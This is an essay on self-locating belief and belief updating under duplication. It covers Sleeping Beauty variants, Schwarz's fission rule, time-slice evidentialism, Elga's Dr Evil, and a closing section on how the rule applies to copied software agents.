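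In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) argue that every defence of a 1/2 credence in heads fails in a variant with a second coin. If the first coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on both days. If it lands heads, the second coin decides which single day she wakes. When she learns that it is Monday, Button and colleagues start from her Sunday credences and remove only the worlds where she sleeps through Monday. This leaves 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for heads, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if she learned that it was Tuesday, so they conclude that it should be 1/3 before she learns either.

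This refutes people who update by uncentred conditioning, but not Schwarz. Learning that it is Monday also rules out the Tuesday waking in the tails worlds. Averaging gives each of the four possible wakings 1/4, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 before and after she learns the day. Another of their variants is harder for Schwarz. In it, the experimenters wake Beauty on the day she would have slept through and tell her that the first coin landed heads. Button and colleagues argue that this should make no difference to what she believes at the other wakings. Schwarz accepts that it does, and that the right answer there is no longer 1/2. Conitzer had already warned that defenders of 1/2 would have to let Beauty's credence depend on what happens at wakings she could tell apart from her present one.

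### A fair coin that nobody has tossed

If Fred's Monday successor tosses the coin, he gives heads a probability of 2/3 before tossing it. Schwarz has to explain this by saying that the successor has learned something relevant. He was certain to find himself on Monday if the coin was going to land heads but, by the shifted probabilities, only half as likely to if it was going to land tails.

This becomes stranger as the number of copies tails would produce increases. Suppose tails would send the signal to a million moons instead of two. The Monday successor then has credence 0.999999 that the fair coin in his hand will land heads. So under Schwarz's rule the number of copies does count, because it determines how strongly learning his location favours heads, although it doesn't affect a successor's credence in heads while he has no idea where he is.

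According to Conitzer, Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed in 2008 that Beauty's rise to 2/3 exposes her to a simple Dutch book. She might accept a Sunday bet that pays $3 on tails and costs $3 on heads, and then, knowing that it is Monday, one that pays $2 on heads and costs $4 on tails. She loses $1 either way. Fred and his Monday successor would lose the same amount between them. But if the coin lands tails, there is also a Tuesday successor, who is not offered the second bet and is $3 up. Averaged over the successors, tails brings a gain of $1, so Fred faces no sure loss. Beauty remains one person with a single balance, and for her Schwarz can only repeat that the reset rules out ideal behaviour.

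In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz finds another difference between Fred's case and Beauty's. Suppose that if the coin landed tails, Fred's Monday successor will be destroyed after the first waking and his Tuesday successor will travel on to a third moon. If it landed heads, the Monday successor will make the trip. The man who wakes on the third moon has survived something that was more dangerous if the coin landed tails, and Schwarz is inclined to give him credence 2/3 in heads. Beauty has faced no such danger by Wednesday, and Schwarz thinks her credence in heads should probably be 1/2.

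### Ackermans's objections

In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty has a lucid dream each night, in which she knows she is dreaming and can reason as well as when awake. The experimenters erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands, so during the dream she does not know whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

Ackermans argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 while she is dreaming. She dreams on both days whatever the outcome, so the dream is no evidence about the coin, and those who follow Lewis think that even waking is not. She must also give some credence to the coin having landed heads and it being Tuesday, since she has not yet learned whether anyone will wake her. Her credence in heads and Monday, x, is therefore less than 1/2. When the experimenters wake her, she rules out heads and Tuesday. Conditioning on this makes her credence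 in heads x / (x + 1/2), which is less than 1/2 whenever x is. If she thought Monday and Tuesday equally likely and independent of the coin, x was 1/4 and her credence in heads after waking is 1/3.

One could object that the original Beauty does not dream. Ackermans replies that a memory of having dreamt is no evidence about the coin, and that a Beauty who did not dream can still work out what she would have believed if she had.

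The argument is powerful against Lewis, but Ackermans concedes that it does not apply to Schwarz's version of the puzzle. In that version, the experimenters erase Beauty's memory only if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, she would remember Monday on Tuesday, so a dreamer with no memory of Monday can already rule out that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. The argument also does not apply to Fred, because if the coin lands heads, there is nobody to dream on Tuesday.

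Ackermans's other objection is to averaging itself. If the experimenters erase Beauty's memory of Monday however the coin lands, then after heads she wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing after Sunday. Her Wednesday beliefs come directly from her Sunday update, so Wednesday seems to count as a successor and take a share of the credence. Ackermans works out what follows for three published versions of the puzzle.

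| Version | When the experimenters erase her memory | Shares if heads | Shares if tails | Credence in heads on waking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, if tails | Monday 1/2 | Monday 1/4, Tuesday 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | Monday night | Monday 1/4, Wednesday 1/4 | Monday 1/4, Tuesday 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every waking | Monday 1/4, Wednesday 1/4 | Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday 1/6 each | 3/7 |

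Beauty knows on Monday that it is not Wednesday, so it is odd that her Wednesday memories should matter. Ackermans makes the point more forcefully with a case in which tails leads to a million wakings, each followed by memory erasure. Beauty immediately learns what day it is on every waking except Monday's and Tuesday's. On those two days her situation seems the same as in the original case. But those two wakings get only two millionths of the credence in tails, and averaging makes her 0.999998 confident of heads.

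For real copies, one can defend this figure in the same way as in the case of the untossed coin, since almost every copy would have learned where he was. The defence is much less convincing for Beauty, who was certain to live through Monday uninformed whichever way the coin landed.

Schwarz could reply that the fission rule, as he first states it, covers only times at which the believer will hold exactly the same credences. Beauty's Wednesday beliefs differ from her Monday ones, so on this reading Wednesday gets no share, and the answer is 1/2 in all three versions. However, Schwarz also suggests extending the rule to successors who receive different evidence, which would give Wednesday a share. He relies on this extension to show that a Beauty who learned the day immediately on waking should give heads 2/3. He does not provide a fully general rule ("Alas, I have none to offer").

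As a repair, Ackermans proposes averaging only over successors who cannot tell their situations apart and adding up the rest. This gives 1/2 in all three versions and in the case of the million wakings. Ackermans then argues that this fails too, because Beauty should also care how accurate she will be after she learns that it is Monday. If that later accuracy has the same weight and is measured by the Brier score, her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42.

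That result depends on the repair. Once Beauty knows that it is Monday, she can tell her situation from Tuesday's, so the repaired rule gives tails on Monday its full weight of 1/2 again. The later stage then favours 1/2 for heads, which conflicts with the 2/3 she reaches by conditioning. Under Schwarz's averaging, tails on Monday keeps its weight of 1/4, and both stages favour the same credences. Schwarz is still inclined to agree that an update should be judged by the whole course of a believer's future beliefs, but he does not know how to score that course and rejects averaging over all of it. If you will die soon after waking on heads and live a long life on tails, such an average would have you wake up confident of heads.

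Schwarz has another reason not to adopt the repair, which is its effect on the physicist who gives the Everett interpretation credence 1/2. Her successors can tell themselves apart as soon as they see the detector, so the repaired rule gives each of them the full 1/2. The single-outcome worlds that fit what she sees have only 1/4, so her credence in the Everett interpretation rises to 2/3 whichever result she sees, as it did under uncentred conditioning.

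## Should copies keep the original's beliefs or judge afresh?

Shifted conditioning makes a successor's credences depend on what the original believed. Evidentialists reject this and hold that Fred's successors should believe whatever their evidence supports when they wake. On their view, what Fred believed on Sunday matters only if it is part of that evidence, for instance because the successors remember it.

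### The case for present evidence

In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden defends a thorough version of this view. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. Hedden holds that what someone ought to believe at a time never depends directly on what they believe at other times, and that their own past and future opinions have no more authority than a stranger's. Sarah Moss calls this approach time-slice epistemology.

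One of Hedden's arguments starts from fission. A woman called Pre enters a teleporter in New York. It destroys her body and builds two duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them is Pre. Hedden thinks we can work out what Lefty should believe without settling that, if we know Lefty's evidence. But ordinary conditioning requires Lefty to update from Pre's credences only if they are the same person.

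Schwarz also sets aside personal identity and relies on successors. Hedden considers a similar move, replacing identity with psychological continuity, but doubts that any precise formula could allow for a relation that comes in degrees and can branch. Transition probabilities largely resolve that doubt. But Hedden also asks why continuity should matter at all. Lefty's continuity with Pre is usually no evidence about the question Lefty is considering, so it is unclear why it should make Pre's credences constrain hers.

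Hedden's other argument is that a person's perspective on the world consists of their present mental state. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, a fair coin toss determines whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, the guardians replace her memory of the voyage with a false memory of the mountains. If she goes by the mountains, she is certain of her route on the way, but she arrives with the same memories as if she had gone by sea. Hedden thinks her credence that she came by the mountains should then drop to 1/2. Conditioning would keep it at 1, because she has learned nothing that bears on her route.

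Hedden holds that each body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, so people may not change their minds on a whim even if their past beliefs have no authority. A believer should take the single correct set of prior credences and condition it on all her present evidence. If she never loses evidence, the results match those of ordinary conditioning. This view requires a single correct set of priors, and many philosophers deny that there is one.

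### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, uses present evidence to determine what duplicates should believe. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has put a duplicate of him in a replica of the base and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Both men are reading the message, and both seem to remember Dr Evil's childhood. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be 50 per cent confident that he is the duplicate. The general principle, called self-locating indifference, is that locations within one world that fit your evidence equally well are equally probable.

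Elga supports the principle with a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of heads. Researchers toss it while a man called Al sleeps, and duplicate him however it lands. On waking, Al should give heads 10 per cent, and he should still do so if he learns that he is Al. Elga's controversial premise is that he should also do so if he learns "either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate". Together, these claims require

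P(heads, Al) / [P(heads, Al) + P(tails, Al)] = P(heads, Al) / [P(heads, Al) + P(tails, duplicate)]

so tails-and-Al must be exactly as probable as tails-and-duplicate. The same reasoning works for heads.

To defend the premise, Elga imagines that the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. If the man who wakes trusted his memories of being Al, he would be relieved to have escaped the coma and would be sure that the coin landed heads, though the chance of heads was only 10 per cent. Al could foresee that whoever woke would reason this way. Elga thinks this reasoning is plainly wrong, and that credence in heads should stay at 10 per cent.

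Critics have attacked the principle itself. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) argues that such principles usually confuse risk, where the probabilities are known, with uncertainty, where they are not. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that rationality never dictates how to set purely self-locating credences. Neither objection shows that a copy should defer to the original's beliefs.

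### Two planets, three locations

Schwarz's rule conflicts with indifference even when every location is in the same world. Suppose you know the universe contains two planets that have been perfect duplicates so far, with you on one and your counterpart on the other. One of you is about to split in two, and you give credence 1/2 to being that person. Afterwards there are three people, none of whom can tell from their evidence which of the three they are.

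| | First successor of the person who split | Second successor | Person who did not split | Credence in being on the planet with the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Schwarz's rule | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Indifference makes you more confident that you live on the planet with the split, even though you knew in advance everything you would experience. If the split produced 99 people, your credence would rise from 1/2 to 99/100.

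Schwarz suggests that indifference may still hold for prior credences. Someone who acquired the same evidence without your history could then rationally give each location 1/3. Two perfectly rational people could therefore have the same priors and evidence and still disagree because their histories differ. An evidentialist will think this refutes the rule.

### Building a brain in a vat

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Philosophers' Imprint, 2025), Schwarz argues that evidentialism is false. In his main case, Vat, you spend a week building a duplicate of your own brain. On Monday, you have good reason to be confident that you are an ordinary person. On Friday, you switch on the duplicate, which has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If your evidence fits being either one, indifference between the two makes you about 50 per cent confident that you are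 the brain in the vat. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the person who built it.

The simplest of Schwarz's four reasons is a principle of conservatism. If a proposition's truth value cannot change, and you would have been just as confident in the proposition had you known beforehand what you were going to learn, then learning that information should not change your confidence. You knew on Monday that a duplicate would exist on Friday, and that knowledge did not make you doubt that you were an ordinary person.

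Evidentialism would also make your beliefs less accurate in a way you could foresee. You would no longer know where you were born or whether you had ever been to school.

You could lose money in the same way. On Monday you pay $0.90 for a ticket that is worth $1 if you went to school. By Saturday you are unsure whether you did, and you sell it back for $0.60, losing $0.30.

Finally, you could manipulate your own beliefs. Suppose you find a lump that may be cancer or a harmless cyst. You could have someone make 100 copies of you, all with harmless cysts, and then become about 99 per cent confident that your own lump was harmless. Elga saw a similar problem. Dr Evil could protect himself by building hundreds of brains that matched his own and would be tortured if they surrendered. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond by building thousands, and so on. Elga was "not entirely comfortable"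 with this, but kept the principle.

Evidentialists can answer that losing information often makes beliefs less accurate, and that nobody calls this irrational. Schwarz replies that nothing in Vat forces you to lose any beliefs.

Hedden's answer to the betting argument is more effective. Your Monday self and your Saturday self each accept a bet that is good given what they believe, but the two bets together lose money. Two prisoners who betray each other can also end up worse off together without either being irrational. Schwarz used much the same defence for Fred's successors, comparing them to separate players who lose money only as a group. So Schwarz needs a reason to treat the earlier and later stages of one person as a unit but two successors as separate players. The loss also depends on leaving out the duplicate. If the bookmaker offers him the equivalent of your Saturday sale, a $0.40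 bet that pays $1 if he never went to school, he gains $0.60, and the two of you together gain $0.30.

Another reply is to count only genuine memories as evidence. You remember going to school, while the duplicate only seems to. Schwarz responds with a case where a treasure is in one of three chests, red, green or blue, each equally likely. You look in the red chest on Monday and the green chest on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, the experimenter puts you that night into the state you would have been in had the chest been empty. By Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is. On this view, if the treasure is in the blue chest, both memories are genuine and you should be almost certain of blue. If it is in the red or green chest, only one memory is genuine and your credence in blue should be 1/2. So your credence in blue rises from 1/3 in every case. Schwarz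 would keep it at 1/3, to allow for the threat to your memory. The same reasoning suggests a credence of 1/2 in Shangri La, so Hedden's example may not divide the two sides after all.

### A gamble with a hundred rooms

Schwarz's other main case, Fission Gamble, involves no loss of evidence. You and your friend Pedro fall asleep, and an experimenter tosses a coin with a 99 per cent chance of heads. On heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 people and leaves you as one person. On tails, it splits you into 99 people instead. Either way, a hundred people wake in separate, identical rooms. You can tell from your memories that you are not one of the Pedros. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

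By indifference, before you take account of who you are, you are equally likely to be in any of the rooms. The probability of not being a Pedro is then 0.01 on heads and 0.99 on tails, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(heads | not a Pedro) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5

Your credence in heads falls from 0.99 to 0.5, even though you knew you would wake in such a room with your own memories. Under Schwarz's rule it stays at 0.99, because shifting divides the 0.01 for tails among your 99 successors and leaves the 0.99 for heads unchanged.

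There is some case for a credence of 0.5 in heads. In a hundred runs of the gamble, you would expect 99 heads, each followed by one person waking with your memories, and one tails, followed by 99 such people waking. Half of these people would wake after heads. But this argument counts every successor in full, so it will not persuade anyone who prefers averaging over successors to adding them up.

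Some time-slice theorists can avoid the drop. In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes argues that someone who wants her present credences to be accurate, but does not know which time-slice she is, should minimise the average error across all the time-slices she might be. From this he derives a form of uncentred conditioning, which leaves your credence in heads at 0.99, since someone with your memories wakes up however the coin lands. But it also brings back the problem of the physicist whose confidence in the Everett interpretation grows whatever she observes. And since Builes relies on Elga's indifference principle within a world, the clash over the two planets remains.

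### Should earlier beliefs bind later ones?

In a 2025 blog post, *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz doubts that he and Meacham have convinced anyone that their rule is correct because, he says, most philosophers do not seem to believe in norms that directly connect past beliefs with present ones.

Schwarz thinks the resistance rests on a misunderstanding. Schwarz's norms govern how a belief state should change, and the old state matters because the change starts there. The norms don't require you to look up your old credences and revise them. If they did, it would be fair to ask what happens when you can't remember those credences, or why you should prefer them to those of an equally sensible stranger. Schwarz also imagines a creature made of one-second segments of different rational people. Each segment might be coherent, but nobody would regard the whole as a rational agent. The blog post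 adds that if evidence were only present sensory input, you would have to give up most beliefs about your surroundings whenever you closed your eyes.

Hedden can answer these examples by saying that a person with closed eyes still has memories, which are part of her present mental state. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, a later reply to Abelard Podgorski, Hedden allows that there may be norms on processes such as reasoning, provided they derive from more basic norms about single moments. Ordinary memory does not decide between the two views. Duplication is a better test because everyone involved can have the same apparent memories.

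### Who counts as a successor?

Vat counts against evidentialism only if the brain in the vat is not your successor. If it were, shifting under Schwarz's own rule would divide your credence between the two locations. An equal division would make you 50 per cent confident that you were the brain, as evidentialists recommend. Schwarz calls the assumption that the brain is not your successor "admittedly not obvious".

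Fred's case needs the opposite assumption, since the copies who wake on the moons count as his successors. In one variant of Vat, a giant scanner and printer copies your kitchen with you in it. The main difference is that Fred's machine destroys the original and the kitchen scanner does not. It is hard to see why that should decide whether the copy inherits your credence, especially for someone who thinks personal identity is irrelevant.

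Schwarz's test is whether the new belief state results from the old one by updating, and he accepts that it is hard to say which processes count. To strengthen the Vat example, he suggests that the builders start with copies of Pedro's brain and change them at random until one happens to match yours. There is much less reason to count that brain as your successor. But the revised example also supports a narrower conclusion, since deliberate copying might still count as fission.

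The same question arises in the Dr Evil case. Schwarz thinks Dr Evil should remain confident that he is Dr Evil, but if the duplicate counts as his successor, dividing credence equally between them gives Elga's answer of 1/2. The question also matters for Elga's coma argument. If Al's duplicate is his successor, one successor wakes whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the credence in heads stays at 10 per cent. If the duplicate is not his successor, Al could expect to wake only after heads, so on waking he should be certain of heads.

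Fission Gamble is a better case for Schwarz because nothing favours one of the 99 people over another. An evidentialist could deny that any of them is your successor, but then you would be certain on waking that you had not split. By the same reasoning, anyone could rule out the Everett interpretation just by continuing to exist, whatever the physical evidence for it.

Believers might also merge, so that one successor has several predecessors. Schwarz sets this case aside in his 2015 paper, but notes Meacham's suggestion of mixing the predecessors' credences. Suppose two people each give 1/3 to A, B and C, exactly one of which is true. One of them rules out C and the other rules out A. An equal mixture of their new credences gives B 1/2, although their combined evidence makes B certain.

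### Copied software agents

Schwarz's 2015 paper asks how to design dividing amoebae, and the same question arises for software, though the paper does not discuss AI. Suppose an operator saves an agent's state and tosses a fair coin, then resumes the state once on heads and twice on tails. No instance can tell which it is. With equal shares, Schwarz's rule gives each instance credence 1/2 in heads.

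Now suppose each instance can buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and one owner bears all the gains and losses. At price p, the owner gains 1 − p on heads and loses 2p on tails. The break-even price satisfies ½(1 − p) = ½(2p), so p = 1/3. An instance with its own account would break even at 1/2. The owner's price is lower only because two instances buy tickets on tails. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) likewise distinguishes copies that value the total wellbeing of everyone from copies that value the average.

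In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Conitzer argues that designers have to specify where one agent ends and another begins, what each agent aims at and, to some extent, how it forms beliefs. The boundaries between agents are still unsettled. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers whether seventeen instances launched by an agent are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model treats an identical deployment as another self. To apply Schwarz's rule, a designer would also have to decide which instances are successors. Two instances resumed from one saved state clearly are, but a copy launched while the original keeps running raises the same question as the brain in the vat.
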